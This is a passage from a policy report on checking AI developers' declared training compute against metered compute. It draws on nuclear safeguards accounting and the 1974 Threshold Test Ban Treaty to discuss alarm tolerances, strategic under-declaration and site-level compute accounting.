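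The regulator also cannot be sure that every developer in its sample reported honestly. If 22 developers had a sigma of 0.10 and a 23rd had declared half its true total, the estimated sigma would be about 0.18, and the tolerance for every developer would rise from 1.18 to 1.34. Building sigma up from its separate sources, as in the earlier error budget, avoids this problem, but the entries in the budget also need testing against real runs.

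The base-rate example assumes that errors are independent across the 97 honest developers. But many of them would use the same chips and monitoring software, so an error in either would affect them all together. Suppose a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.10 makes up part of the total sigma of 0.20. If the shared error were one standard deviation high, about nine honest developers would set off alarms. If it were one standard deviation low, fewer than one would. The long-run average is still about five, but a regulator that received nine alarms in a year could mistake a shared measurement error for widespread cheating. It can guard against this by comparing ratios across developers. If the typical ratio for a chip model is 1.10, the regulator should correct the readings before it questions anyone.

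Repeating a test helps only when the errors change between tests. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* needs more than one suspicious window of time to raise an alarm, and the strictest rule tested required five out of five. Brief disturbances in the current rarely last that long. The error in a year's total compute is mostly systematic, so five monthly comparisons with the same counters would largely repeat one another. If the monthly errors were independent, a regulator that applied the 5 percent rule every month would flag 46 percent of honest developers at least once a year.

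The formulas assume that an honest developer's ratio is 1 on average. OIML's guide likewise assumes that measurements have already been corrected for every significant systematic effect. Without an adjustment for recomputation, the 5 percent rule at a sigma of 0.20 would flag the honest operator in Scher and Thiergart's example, whose ratio is 1.5, about 65 percent of the time.

Cautious assumptions can introduce a bias of the same kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a method in which the verifier assumes a high utilisation, so that nobody can hide compute by running chips more efficiently than expected. If the verifier assumed 50 percent and an honest developer achieved 35, M/D would be 1.43, and the rule would flag the developer about 55 percent of the time. The paper suggests using the best utilisation achievable in practice instead of a large overestimate, or helping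 the developer reach the assumed rate. A regulator that keeps its cautious assumption should at least not tighten the tolerance out of caution too.

The detection rates above assume that a dishonest developer falsifies only D. A developer that could also alter the logs would make M match D, and at k = 1.645 the rule would flag it about 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for an honest developer, however small sigma was. If one of the three dishonest developers in the example could do this, the average number caught would fall from 2.90 to 1.98, and lowering k would mostly add false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore requires hardware and software that the other side has not compromised, along with measures such as tamper-evident packaging and cameras around the sensors.

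## How nuclear safeguards and the test ban treaty set their margins

Nuclear inspectors and seismologists had to decide how far a measurement could differ from a declaration before they objected, long before anyone proposed metering AI chips. The inspectors were looking for missing plutonium and uranium, and the seismologists were checking from thousands of kilometres away whether Soviet weapons tests stayed below 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. In both cases the measurement error was large enough to hide a serious violation.

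### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Plants keep accounts of their material and periodically measure what they actually have. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the two:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

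If a plant handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Plants that process powders and liquids expect some MUF because no measurement is exact. MUF can also be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained material.

The standard deviation of MUF, written σMUF, combines the measurement errors in all four terms, much as sigma combines the errors in metered and declared compute. The agency typically treats MUF as significant if it is more than two or three σMUF from zero. The exact limit depends on the false-alarm rate, which the agency keeps low (it gives 1 percent as an example) because inspectors must investigate every alarm. The alarm rule for M/D follows the same logic.

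The agency also has a table of how large σMUF should be, based on operating experience from the 1970s. It expects 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.3 percent at a plant that makes uranium fuel, 1 percent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel and 25 percent at a waste store. A separate list, the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), covers individual measurements, such as weighing a container or analysing a sample. When the agency evaluates a plant's accounts, it compares σMUF with the expected value, so it can spot poor measurement even when MUF itself does not look suspicious.

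Inspectors are trying to detect a fixed amount of nuclear material, called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Measurement error grows with the size of the plant, but the significant quantity stays the same.

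### A 1 percent error at a large plant

Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At the expected uncertainty of 1 percent, σMUF is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The table compares this plant with two smaller ones, using a one-sided test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| Plutonium handled in a year (illustrative) | σMUF | MUF that triggers an alarm | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
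|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 95 percent |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 23 kg | 6 percent |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 186 kg | 1.3 percent |

At the largest plant, stealing 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 1 percent to 1.3 percent. For a 90 percent chance of an alarm, about 289 kg would have to be missing, or 36 significant quantities. To have the same chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, the plant would need a σMUF of 8 ÷ (2.326 + 1.282) = 2.2 kg, which is less than 0.03 percent of what it handles.

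Measuring the stock more often helps a little. If the plant closed its accounts every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg and σMUF would be 6.7 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself. The chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg in one month would rise to 13 percent. A theft of 0.7 kg every month would still be almost undetectable in any single balance. The agency therefore also adds up MUF over several periods and looks for trends, but a scale that always reads slightly high also produces a trend.

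The agency acknowledges the problem in its glossary, which describes "diversion into MUF", in which an operator removes material, leaves the shortfall in the accounts and relies on σMUF to hide it. According to the glossary, the chance of detecting this is low when a plant's stock or throughput is very large.

### What the inspectors add

Since the accounts cannot settle the matter at a large plant, inspectors collect other evidence. They measure some of the containers themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures. This catches an operator who removes material and falsifies the records so that MUF stays near zero. The agency's formula for the number of containers to check is

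n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of containers, d is the smallest number an operator would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Suppose a store holds 100 drums with 2 kg of plutonium in each. An operator would have to empty at least four to get 8 kg. The agency commonly works to detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which would mean checking 6, 16 or 44 drums.

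The real chance of detection can be lower, because inspectors must also measure a drum accurately enough to notice that material is missing. An operator who took 0.1 kg from each of 80 drums would also have 8 kg, but each drum would be only 5 percent short. The agency therefore divides the sample among several methods, using precise measurements to find small shortfalls and quicker ones to find empty drums.

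Inspectors also check the material that operators remove from the accounts. An operator can write off plutonium as waste or as a processing loss, and if nobody verifies the entry, the operator can use it to bring MUF back to any figure it wants. The agency calls such entries "MUF tuners".

Cameras and seals show whether anyone moved or opened a container between visits. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the agency's standard agreement can allow continuous inspection, in which inspectors witness key operations and record data as the material moves. Some plants also have automated systems that match the operator's declared events with data from the agency's sensors.

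Safeguards also need to detect missing material quickly. The agency estimates that a country with its weapons facilities ready could turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks, so an annual material balance could reveal a loss months too late.

### Compute cannot be weighed again

Comparing metered with declared compute is most like inspectors checking a drum of nuclear material, because both test the operator's figure against an outside measurement. The nearest equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) would be the unexplained compute across a whole site.

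A compute regulator could publish an expected sigma for each kind of evidence, as the agency does for each kind of plant. In the illustrative budgets, sigma was 0.09 with chip counters and 0.32 with an assumed utilisation. A developer that had chip counters but a sigma of 0.20 would then have to improve its records rather than claim a wider tolerance.

The regulator should also treat deductions as the agency treats entries that can be used to adjust MUF. A claim that some of the logged compute went to evaluations or an abandoned branch lowers M, just as a waste entry lowers MUF, and the regulator can verify it separately. It could use the agency's sampling formula to check claims about recomputation. If a developer had overstated recomputation in 100 of 1,000 equal segments of a training run, rerunning 23 segments chosen at random would give a 90 percent chance of including at least one overstated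 segment.

As in the plutonium example, a fixed percentage tolerance allows a larger absolute gap as quantities grow. With a sigma of 0.09 and a tolerance of 1.16, a developer that declared 10^26 FLOP could have up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained without triggering an alarm, which is more than a training run at the European threshold. Following the safeguards approach would mean asking the largest developers for more kinds of evidence, since no realistic improvement in the meter would make the unexplained amount small.

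But plutonium, unlike compute, is still there after it is measured, so an inspector who doubts a reading can weigh the drum again. Errors in measuring the stock also tend to come to light, because this year's closing stock is next year's opening stock. If a plant overstates its closing stock by 5 kg, MUF will be 5 kg too low this year and 5 kg too high the next.

After a training run ends, only the model and the records remain, so a regulator that finds a gap in the logs cannot go back and measure the missing compute. Repeating a segment from a saved copy of the model is the closest equivalent to reweighing a drum of nuclear material, but it shows how much compute the segment needs, which may differ from what the chips actually did. Compute is also not conserved. Missing plutonium must be somewhere, but a chip with an unrecorded hour may have been used for secret training or left idle.

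Compute also has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The 8 kg figure is approximate but has a physical basis, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. There is no known amount of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous. A compute regulator could aim to detect 10^24 or 10^25 unexplained FLOP, but the figure would be a policy choice.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, resembles a compute threshold more closely, because its limit was also a political choice. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls that the negotiators left the limit to the two countries' leaders, and that he had expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

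Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but both considered themselves bound by it. American seismologists had to monitor Soviet tests from a distance. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides the task into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, but yield estimation was "remarkably contentious".

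The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why analysts would greatly overestimate Soviet yields unless they corrected for differences in rock between test sites. Seismologists estimated an explosion's yield from the size of its seismic waves, using a relationship fitted to American and French tests of known size and calibrated for the Nevada test site. The rock beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the waves strongly.

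Even with a correction, officials usually described seismic yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that the true yield had a 95 percent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range was 75 to 300. On a natural logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is about 0.35, close to that of a regulator's compute estimate when it has to guess utilisation.

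The table applies the 5 percent alarm rule to the three levels of accuracy that the Office discussed. The last two columns are this report's calculations from the Office's figures.

| Method | Uncertainty factor (95 percent) | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Reading that triggers an alarm | Chance of catching one 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote seismology as officials described it | 2 | 0.35 | 268 kilotons | 62 percent |
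| Remote seismology with newer methods | 1.5 | 0.21 | 211 kilotons | 96 percent |
| On-site measurement, or calibrated seismology | 1.3 | 0.13 | 187 kilotons | Over 99.9 percent |

The Office reached a similar alarm level less formally, by comparison with speed limits. Police enforcing a limit of 55 miles per hour do not ticket a driver at 58.7 but do above 65, and the Office suggested that by this standard a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would point to a likely violation. It added that the Soviet Union still could not test at 180 kilotons with confidence, because a test of that size could easily read above 200.

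### The dispute over Soviet tests

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. That judgment depended heavily on the correction for geology. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, critics of the treaty faulted the Carter administration for introducing a correction in 1977 instead of challenging the Soviet Union. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons, they wrote, now counted as compliant. If so, the correction alone was about as large as the factor of two.

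The correction was convenient for anyone who wanted to avoid a confrontation, as its critics said, but that does not make it wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that analysts had still not properly accounted for the geology, and that this had led to false claims of Soviet cheating.

The Office looked at the whole pattern of tests instead of the highest readings. Of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974, about ten had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number came out above the limit. All the Soviet and American estimates were within the range that measurement error would produce if every test had been at or below the limit. Several statistical studies, including an early one from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found that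 the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

Some high readings were to be expected. The Office calculated that if a country fired 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, and the estimates were accurate to a factor of two, there was a 92 percent chance that at least one estimate would be 225 kilotons or more. A compute regulator that checked 20 honest developers would have the same problem if it judged them by the most extreme ratio of metered to declared compute.

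The Office also criticised how officials had presented the uncertainty to the Senate. They had said that a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been 300, which made it sound as if the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit unnoticed. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or lower, and the chance of this happening with three such tests was about 1 in 64,000.

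These odds somewhat overstate how well the monitoring system would catch cheating. As the Office conceded, a country testing above the limit does not need a reading below 150 kilotons, only one low enough to be attributed to measurement error. If the alarm were set at 268 kilotons, a 300-kiloton test would go unflagged 38 percent of the time. Three in a row would all go unflagged about 5 percent of the time, so a long series of large tests would still be very risky for the country conducting them.

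That reassurance depends on random errors, which prevent a cheat from knowing in advance whether the next reading will be high or low. It does not apply well to compute, where the error in a long run's total is mostly systematic. A developer whose counters always read 10 percent low can discover this by comparing them with its own records. Large training runs are also much rarer than Soviet nuclear tests were, so the regulator has fewer chances to notice a pattern.

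### A cable in the ground

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet yields on site. Its preferred system, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the one that held the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable and shortened the circuit. Instruments on the surface timed the shortening, and analysts calculated the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons. But each measurement required American staff and equipment at the Soviet test site.

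The Office saw a cheaper way to use CORRTEX. Seismologists could correct their own estimates for a site using CORRTEX measurements of a few explosions there, and remote seismology would then be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Combining several independent seismic methods would also help, but only with random error. Three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, would together be accurate to a factor of 1.5.

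The two governments tried the comparison on a Soviet explosion on 14 September 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield from seismic waves at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that this supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied with the treaty. One explosion cannot validate every earlier estimate, but this one tested the correction against an independent measurement. The US Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had agreed on extensive new verification protocols, as van der Vink and Paine recount.

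By then, the standard for acceptable uncertainty had also tightened. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of two good enough. By 1987 the administration was asking for 1.3, and many people suspected that it had chosen this figure because CORRTEX could meet it. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the standard should reflect how much protection a country needs against cheating, regardless of what a particular instrument can achieve. The same objection applies to a compute regulator that sets its tolerance at 5 percent because a new chip meter happens to be that accurate.

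The factors were not always comparable. The original factor of two described a 90 percent range, while later officials used 95 percent. The Office put the 1974 standard at about 2.5 on the 95 percent basis, although a normal distribution of the logarithms gives only 2.3. Sykes and Ekstrom's uncertainty factor of 1.28 describes a 68 percent range and corresponds to about 1.6 at 95 percent, so it is not equivalent to CORRTEX's 1.3. The Commission's 30 percent margin has no stated confidence level, so it could be misread in the same way.

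### Calibrating compute like a test site

For a compute regulator, the most useful part of this history is the calibration. Utilisation converts chip-hours, which an outsider can observe, into compute, roughly as the Nevada formula converted seismic waves into explosive yield. A utilisation rate measured elsewhere can be badly wrong. For some jobs in the Nvidia data, assuming a typical rate would have overstated compute by more than a factor of two, which was the gap between the two sides in the test ban dispute.

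A regulator could copy the 1988 experiment by measuring a few training runs with trusted equipment, inside the data centre and with the developer's agreement, and use the results to correct its cheaper estimates for similar runs. It should publish its method before it knows which developers the correction would clear, to avoid the suspicion that surrounded the 1977 correction.

The calibration would not last as long, though, because the rock beneath Kazakhstan stayed the same between tests, while utilisation changes with the model's design, the software and the size of the cluster, and may also rise from year to year.

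The treaty's drafters had also allowed for accidental breaches. Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A developer that plans a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP may also overshoot, but it has less need of such a clause. Unlike a weapons tester, who cannot stop an explosion as it nears the 150-kiloton limit, a developer can watch its total rise for weeks and either stop or notify the regulator.

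A small breach also does little harm in itself. The Office advised negotiators not to set a limit just below a yield at which especially important tests become possible, so that a slight excess, real or apparent, would matter little. A compute threshold meets that condition almost automatically, because capability does not jump at 10^25 FLOP.

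## Developers who know the margin

The error rates so far assume that a dishonest developer ignores the tolerance when deciding how much compute to leave out, but developers can read the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from a statistical test like the one for M/D and models it as a game, because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation. One of the two models it solves covers nuclear material accounts, where the test uses the amount of material unaccounted for.

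### Declaring at the edge

With a sigma of 0.20 and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the tolerance for M/D is 1.39. A developer that cannot predict M has limited room to under-declare. An honest declaration has a 5 percent chance of triggering an alarm. Declaring about 93 percent of the true total raises that chance to 10 percent, and declaring 72 percent raises it to 50 percent.

But measurement error deters cheating only when the developer has to guess M, and most developers could predict it because they run the chips or receive the cloud company's bills. A developer that has seen M can divide it by 1.39, declare the result and be sure of passing. If the adjusted logs came to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it could declare 9.4 × 10^24, just below the European threshold.

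The regulator does nothing at any ratio up to 1.39, so a developer that benefits from a lower figure benefits most by declaring one that brings the ratio to exactly 1.39. The Commission asks providers for their best judgement, and even an honest provider with two or three defensible estimates has a reason to pick the lowest. If many did so, declarations would drift downwards without anyone clearly breaking a rule.

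This would show up in the ratios of metered to declared compute. Among 100 honest declarations with a sigma of 0.20, about eight should have ratios between 1.25 and 1.39. A regulator that found 20 in that range could be fairly sure that some developers were deliberately under-declaring within the margin, but would not know which ones. With only a handful of large models a year, collecting that much evidence would take a long time.

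The regulator could instead require the declaration before the developer learns M. That would need a meter that reports only to the regulator, and a developer with good records could still estimate M fairly well.

### Publishing, hiding or varying the tolerance

If the tolerance is secret, developers cannot see where the limit is, but honest developers also cannot tell how good their records must be. The tolerance would not stay secret for long, since a developer would learn that its ratio was acceptable each time a declaration passed without questions. A regulator that fined a company for missing an unpublished standard would also probably struggle to defend the fine in court.

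Varying the scrutiny works better. The table compares three rules at a sigma of 0.20. The last two columns show the chance that the regulator questions a developer that has seen M and chosen its ratio deliberately.

| Rule (illustrative) | Honest developers questioned | Chosen ratio of 1.18 | Chosen ratio of 1.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance of 1.39 | 5 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed tolerance of 1.39, plus a random tenth of the rest | 14.5 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
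| Tolerance drawn at random between 1 and 1.39 for each declaration | 23 percent | 50 percent | 98 percent |

The random tolerance removes the safe zone entirely, but the regulator would question almost a quarter of honest developers. Random checks are cheaper. Whether a 10 percent chance is enough depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. If under-reporting is worth g when nobody checks and costs l when a check exposes it, it stops paying once the probability of a check exceeds

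p = g ÷ (g + l)

A 10 percent chance of a check is therefore enough to deter under-reporting if the loss is more than nine times the gain. For a provider with an annual turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €30 million, so a 10 percent chance would deter it if it stood to gain less than about €3.3 million. This assumes that every check uncovers the truth and leads to the full fine, so the actual deterrent is probably weaker.

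The threat works only if developers believe it. A regulator that decided case by case whether a check was worth the money would tend to skip checks when it expected honesty, and developers would know that. Avenhaus and colleagues describe an alternative called leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Von Stengel studies a related game in which an operator may steal nuclear material a little at a time, and shows that an inspector who commits to a strategy can induce legal behaviour as long as some inspections remain. A regulator that used up its year's checks by June would lose that effect for the rest of the year.

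Announcing exactly which records the regulator will check is riskier. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned more hours for accounts they expected regulators to inspect and fewer for others, even when the inspected accounts had no higher risk of error. Developers who knew that a regulator checked only recomputation might neglect their records of evaluations and abandoned branches.

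*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making some details of a verification system public and keeping others confidential. For compute declarations, the regulator could publish its method, its tolerance and the share of declarations it checks at random, but not which ones it will pick. The report also proposes applying penalties partially, or with some probability, to stop a state from building a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones. This would also make it less attractive for developers to stay just inside the margin, because the expected penalty would rise with the gap instead of jumping at 1.39.

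### Pooling reports to find a steady bias

A developer that shades every declaration by the same amount is easier to catch over several reports than in any single one. The regulator can average ln(M/D) over n reports and calculate

z = √n × average of ln(M/D) ÷ sigma

The result, z, measures how far the average is from zero, in units of its own standard deviation. If each declaration is 20 percent too low, the average of ln(M/D) should be about 0.223. With a sigma of 0.20 and one report, z is about 1.1, which is below the alarm level of 1.645. The regulator would catch the developer only 30 percent of the time. With nine reports, z is about 3.3 and the chance of catching the developer rises to 96 percent.

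Testing the nine reports separately would also catch this developer at least once about 96 percent of the time, but it would flag 37 percent of honest developers, compared with 5 percent for the pooled test. The pooled test also leaves a developer that knows M less room to under-declare, because an average ratio above about 1.12 over nine reports raises an alarm.

This all assumes that the errors in the nine reports are independent. If the same counters read 25 percent too high in every run, an honest developer's nine ratios would look just like those of a developer that always declared 20 percent too little. Averaging reduces errors that vary between reports, but not an error they all share. In the table, total sigma stays at 0.20 while the part common to all the reports grows.

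| Standard deviation of the shared error | z for one report | z for nine reports | z for any number of reports, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 3.3 | No limit |
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A regulator that wrongly assumed the errors were independent would also accuse more honest developers. With a shared error of 0.10, the nine-report test would flag 17 percent of them instead of 5 percent.

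Errors that are systematic within one training run are not always shared between runs. The regulator may misjudge the recomputation ratio in different directions for two models with different designs, but a fault in the counters would probably affect both. The regulator should therefore estimate the shared error separately before pooling results across runs.

Comparing developers that use the same chips can reveal an error shared by their counters, but this method fails if the developers all know the margin and under-report within it. If every developer declared 20 percent less compute than it used, the typical ratio of metered to declared compute would be 1.25. A regulator that attributed this to counter error would correct the readings and erase the under-reporting from its data. The regulator therefore has to base its correction on runs it has measured with trusted equipment.

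### Adding up the phases of one model

A model's compute comes from several phases, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The regulator should add them up before comparing M with D, because the European threshold applies to the cumulative total.

Comparing totals for the whole model also prevents false alarms caused by labelling. An honest developer might declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, while its scheduling software records some late pre-training jobs as fine-tuning. The logs would then show 7 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24. The ratio of metered to declared compute would be 1.5 for fine-tuning, which would trigger an alarm at a tolerance of 1.39, but 1 for the whole model.

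*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) asks when later training is large enough to matter. Fine-tuning usually costs less than 1 percent of pre-training, and the paper considers it undesirable to count every such addition. It would count fine-tuning that is extensive enough to give the model new capabilities, and it puts the smallest detectable change at about 15 percent of training compute, whether the developer adds it at once or in instalments. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's error falls very slowly as compute grows. Cutting the error by 2 percent takes

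0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) = 1.144

times the compute, an increase of 14.4 percent.

By the same formula, the tolerance of 1.16 for a developer with chip counters would hide an improvement of roughly this minimum size, while 1.39 would hide a fall in error of about 5 percent. The formula describes general training, so it is little help in predicting the effect of small, targeted stages that sharply improve one ability.

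*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also points out that a customer can train part of a model with one cloud company and continue with another, so that neither sees a total above the threshold. It suggests that cloud companies also watch how fast a customer computes, since a rate high enough for a reportable run can stand out before the total does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

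### Accounting for a whole site

The ratio M/D can be calculated only for a declared model. To look for undeclared models, a regulator can use compute accounting, in which an operator shows that its declared work used so much of a site's chip time that too little was left for an undeclared training run.

Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds of evidence. Re-running samples of declared work can show that the chips did a particular job. Limits on the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips can show that those chips could not have taken part in a large run. The second kind avoids arguments about recomputation, because the regulator does not need to know how many operations the chips performed.

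*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a simpler version for cloud companies, which would add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours billed to that customer. This would reveal jobs missing from the list, but both figures come from the same company.

The main difficulty is converting declared operations into chip time. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One of its methods uses this formula:

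chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier assumes high utilisation so that an efficient operator cannot finish its declared work early and use the spare time for something else.

This caution can make an honest developer appear to be hiding compute. A site with 100,000 H100s might use all 876 million of its chip-hours in a year on declared work. If the chips average 40 percent utilisation and the verifier assumes 50 percent, that work accounts for only 80 percent of the hours. The other 175 million chip-hours would be enough for about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation, or three training runs at the threshold in American state laws.

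As with a single declared model, the verifier can assume a realistic utilisation rate or help the operator reach the assumed one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that the operator could pay for this help, since it would save on electricity, and that payment would ease concerns about handing over technology. It acknowledges that "significant error bars may remain" and suggests monitoring power as a backstop, since a new technique that raised utilisation above the assumed rate might change the pattern of power use.

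Power monitoring also produces false alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a monitor on one chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but even a rate a hundred times lower would be unmanageable if each alarm needed a follow-up.

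*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* instead uses the power draw of a whole facility to distinguish one running its declared work from one that has broken its declaration by replacing work for users with training. Training repeats the same steps, so its power draw pulses at a steady rate, set at 0.9 times a second in one simulated example. Work for users has no such pulse. The test can suggest that training is taking place, but the verifier would still need the accounts to judge how much.

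### Why percentages fail at a large site

At 40 percent utilisation, the site's 100,000 chips perform this much computation in a year:

100,000 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

An unexplained 5 percent amounts to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the European threshold, about one and a half times the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and equivalent to 5,000 chips running all year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so the margin could hide the large-scale use that the accounting is meant to find.

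| H100s on site (illustrative) | FLOP in a year | 5 percent of the total | Share equal to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^23 | 79 percent |
| 16,384 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 | 4.8 percent |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^25 | 0.8 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^26 | 0.08 percent |

The same percentage is needlessly strict at the smallest site and nearly useless at the largest.

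Checking the accounts more often helps only with concentrated runs. The 100,000-chip site could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days, which would stand out in a weekly account, where 5 percent is only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. But a run on 5,000 chips would use 5 percent of the site's compute each week, so the regulator would also have to add up the gaps across weeks.

Better measurement probably won't be enough either. The regulator would need a sigma of about 0.24 percent to have a 95 percent chance of detecting 10^25 unexplained FLOP at this site with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Meta saw the speed of its Llama 3 training vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day alone.

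The regulator can instead shrink the part of the site whose compute it has to estimate. If limited connections ruled out 84 percent of the chips, the remaining 16,000 would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and 5 percent of that is 10^25. The regulator should keep some of the allowance in reserve, because a false declaration and an undeclared job could each be small enough to pass but together make a large violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests halving the limit for each check, so ruling out a total of 10^25 FLOP would mean allowing 5 × 10^24 per check.

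A site-level margin therefore has to be set in FLOP, and the regulator can then work out the percentage that each site must achieve. The amount will need revising. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define a compute threshold for international agreements as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and warn that it may fall over time. If it does, more operators could break the rules and enforcement would cost more. If the threshold fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, the 100,000-chip site would have to explain all but 0.08 percent of its compute.

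## Rules for gaps near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

If a developer declares half the compute that its chips logged, M/D is 2, whatever the size of the model, but the legal effect depends on where the two figures fall. If it declared 2 × 10^24 FLOP and its chips logged 4 × 10^24, both figures are below every threshold in force, so correcting the declaration adds no legal duties. If it declared 6 × 10^24 and its chips logged 1.2 × 10^25, it appears to have crossed the European threshold without notifying anyone, and under the corrected figure the full set of systemic-risk duties applies. If it declared 3 × 10^25 and its chips logged 6 × 10^25, the European duties apply on either figure.

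Declaring too little compute still has some effects when a model is far above the threshold. It understates how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which matters if the provider contests the classification. It also lowers the point at which a firm that modifies the model becomes a provider itself, which is one-third of the original model's training compute. If a developer declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 6 × 10^25, that point falls from 2 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^25. A firm that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on its modification could then take on a provider's duties only because the original developer had declared too little.

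Most models are too far from a threshold for a twofold error to change their duties. Suppose 100 models have true totals spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. About 20 would lie within a factor of two of the European threshold, half of them on each side. A twofold error could change European duties only for those models.

Real totals may bunch more closely, because developers who want to avoid the duties have a reason to plan runs of 8 or 9 × 10^24. OIML points out that wrong decisions become more likely when a process turns out many items close to the limit. If ten honest developers had totals spread between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and the metering error had a standard deviation of 0.20 on the logarithmic scale, about three would be metered above the threshold.

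### How much precision a rough threshold deserves

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, suggest how to measure training compute but add that the exact details of the method are "not critical", because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold difference equals about six months of growth.

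Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models is now growing slightly faster, at fivefold a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The uncertainty range is four- to sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI finds slower growth of 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months.

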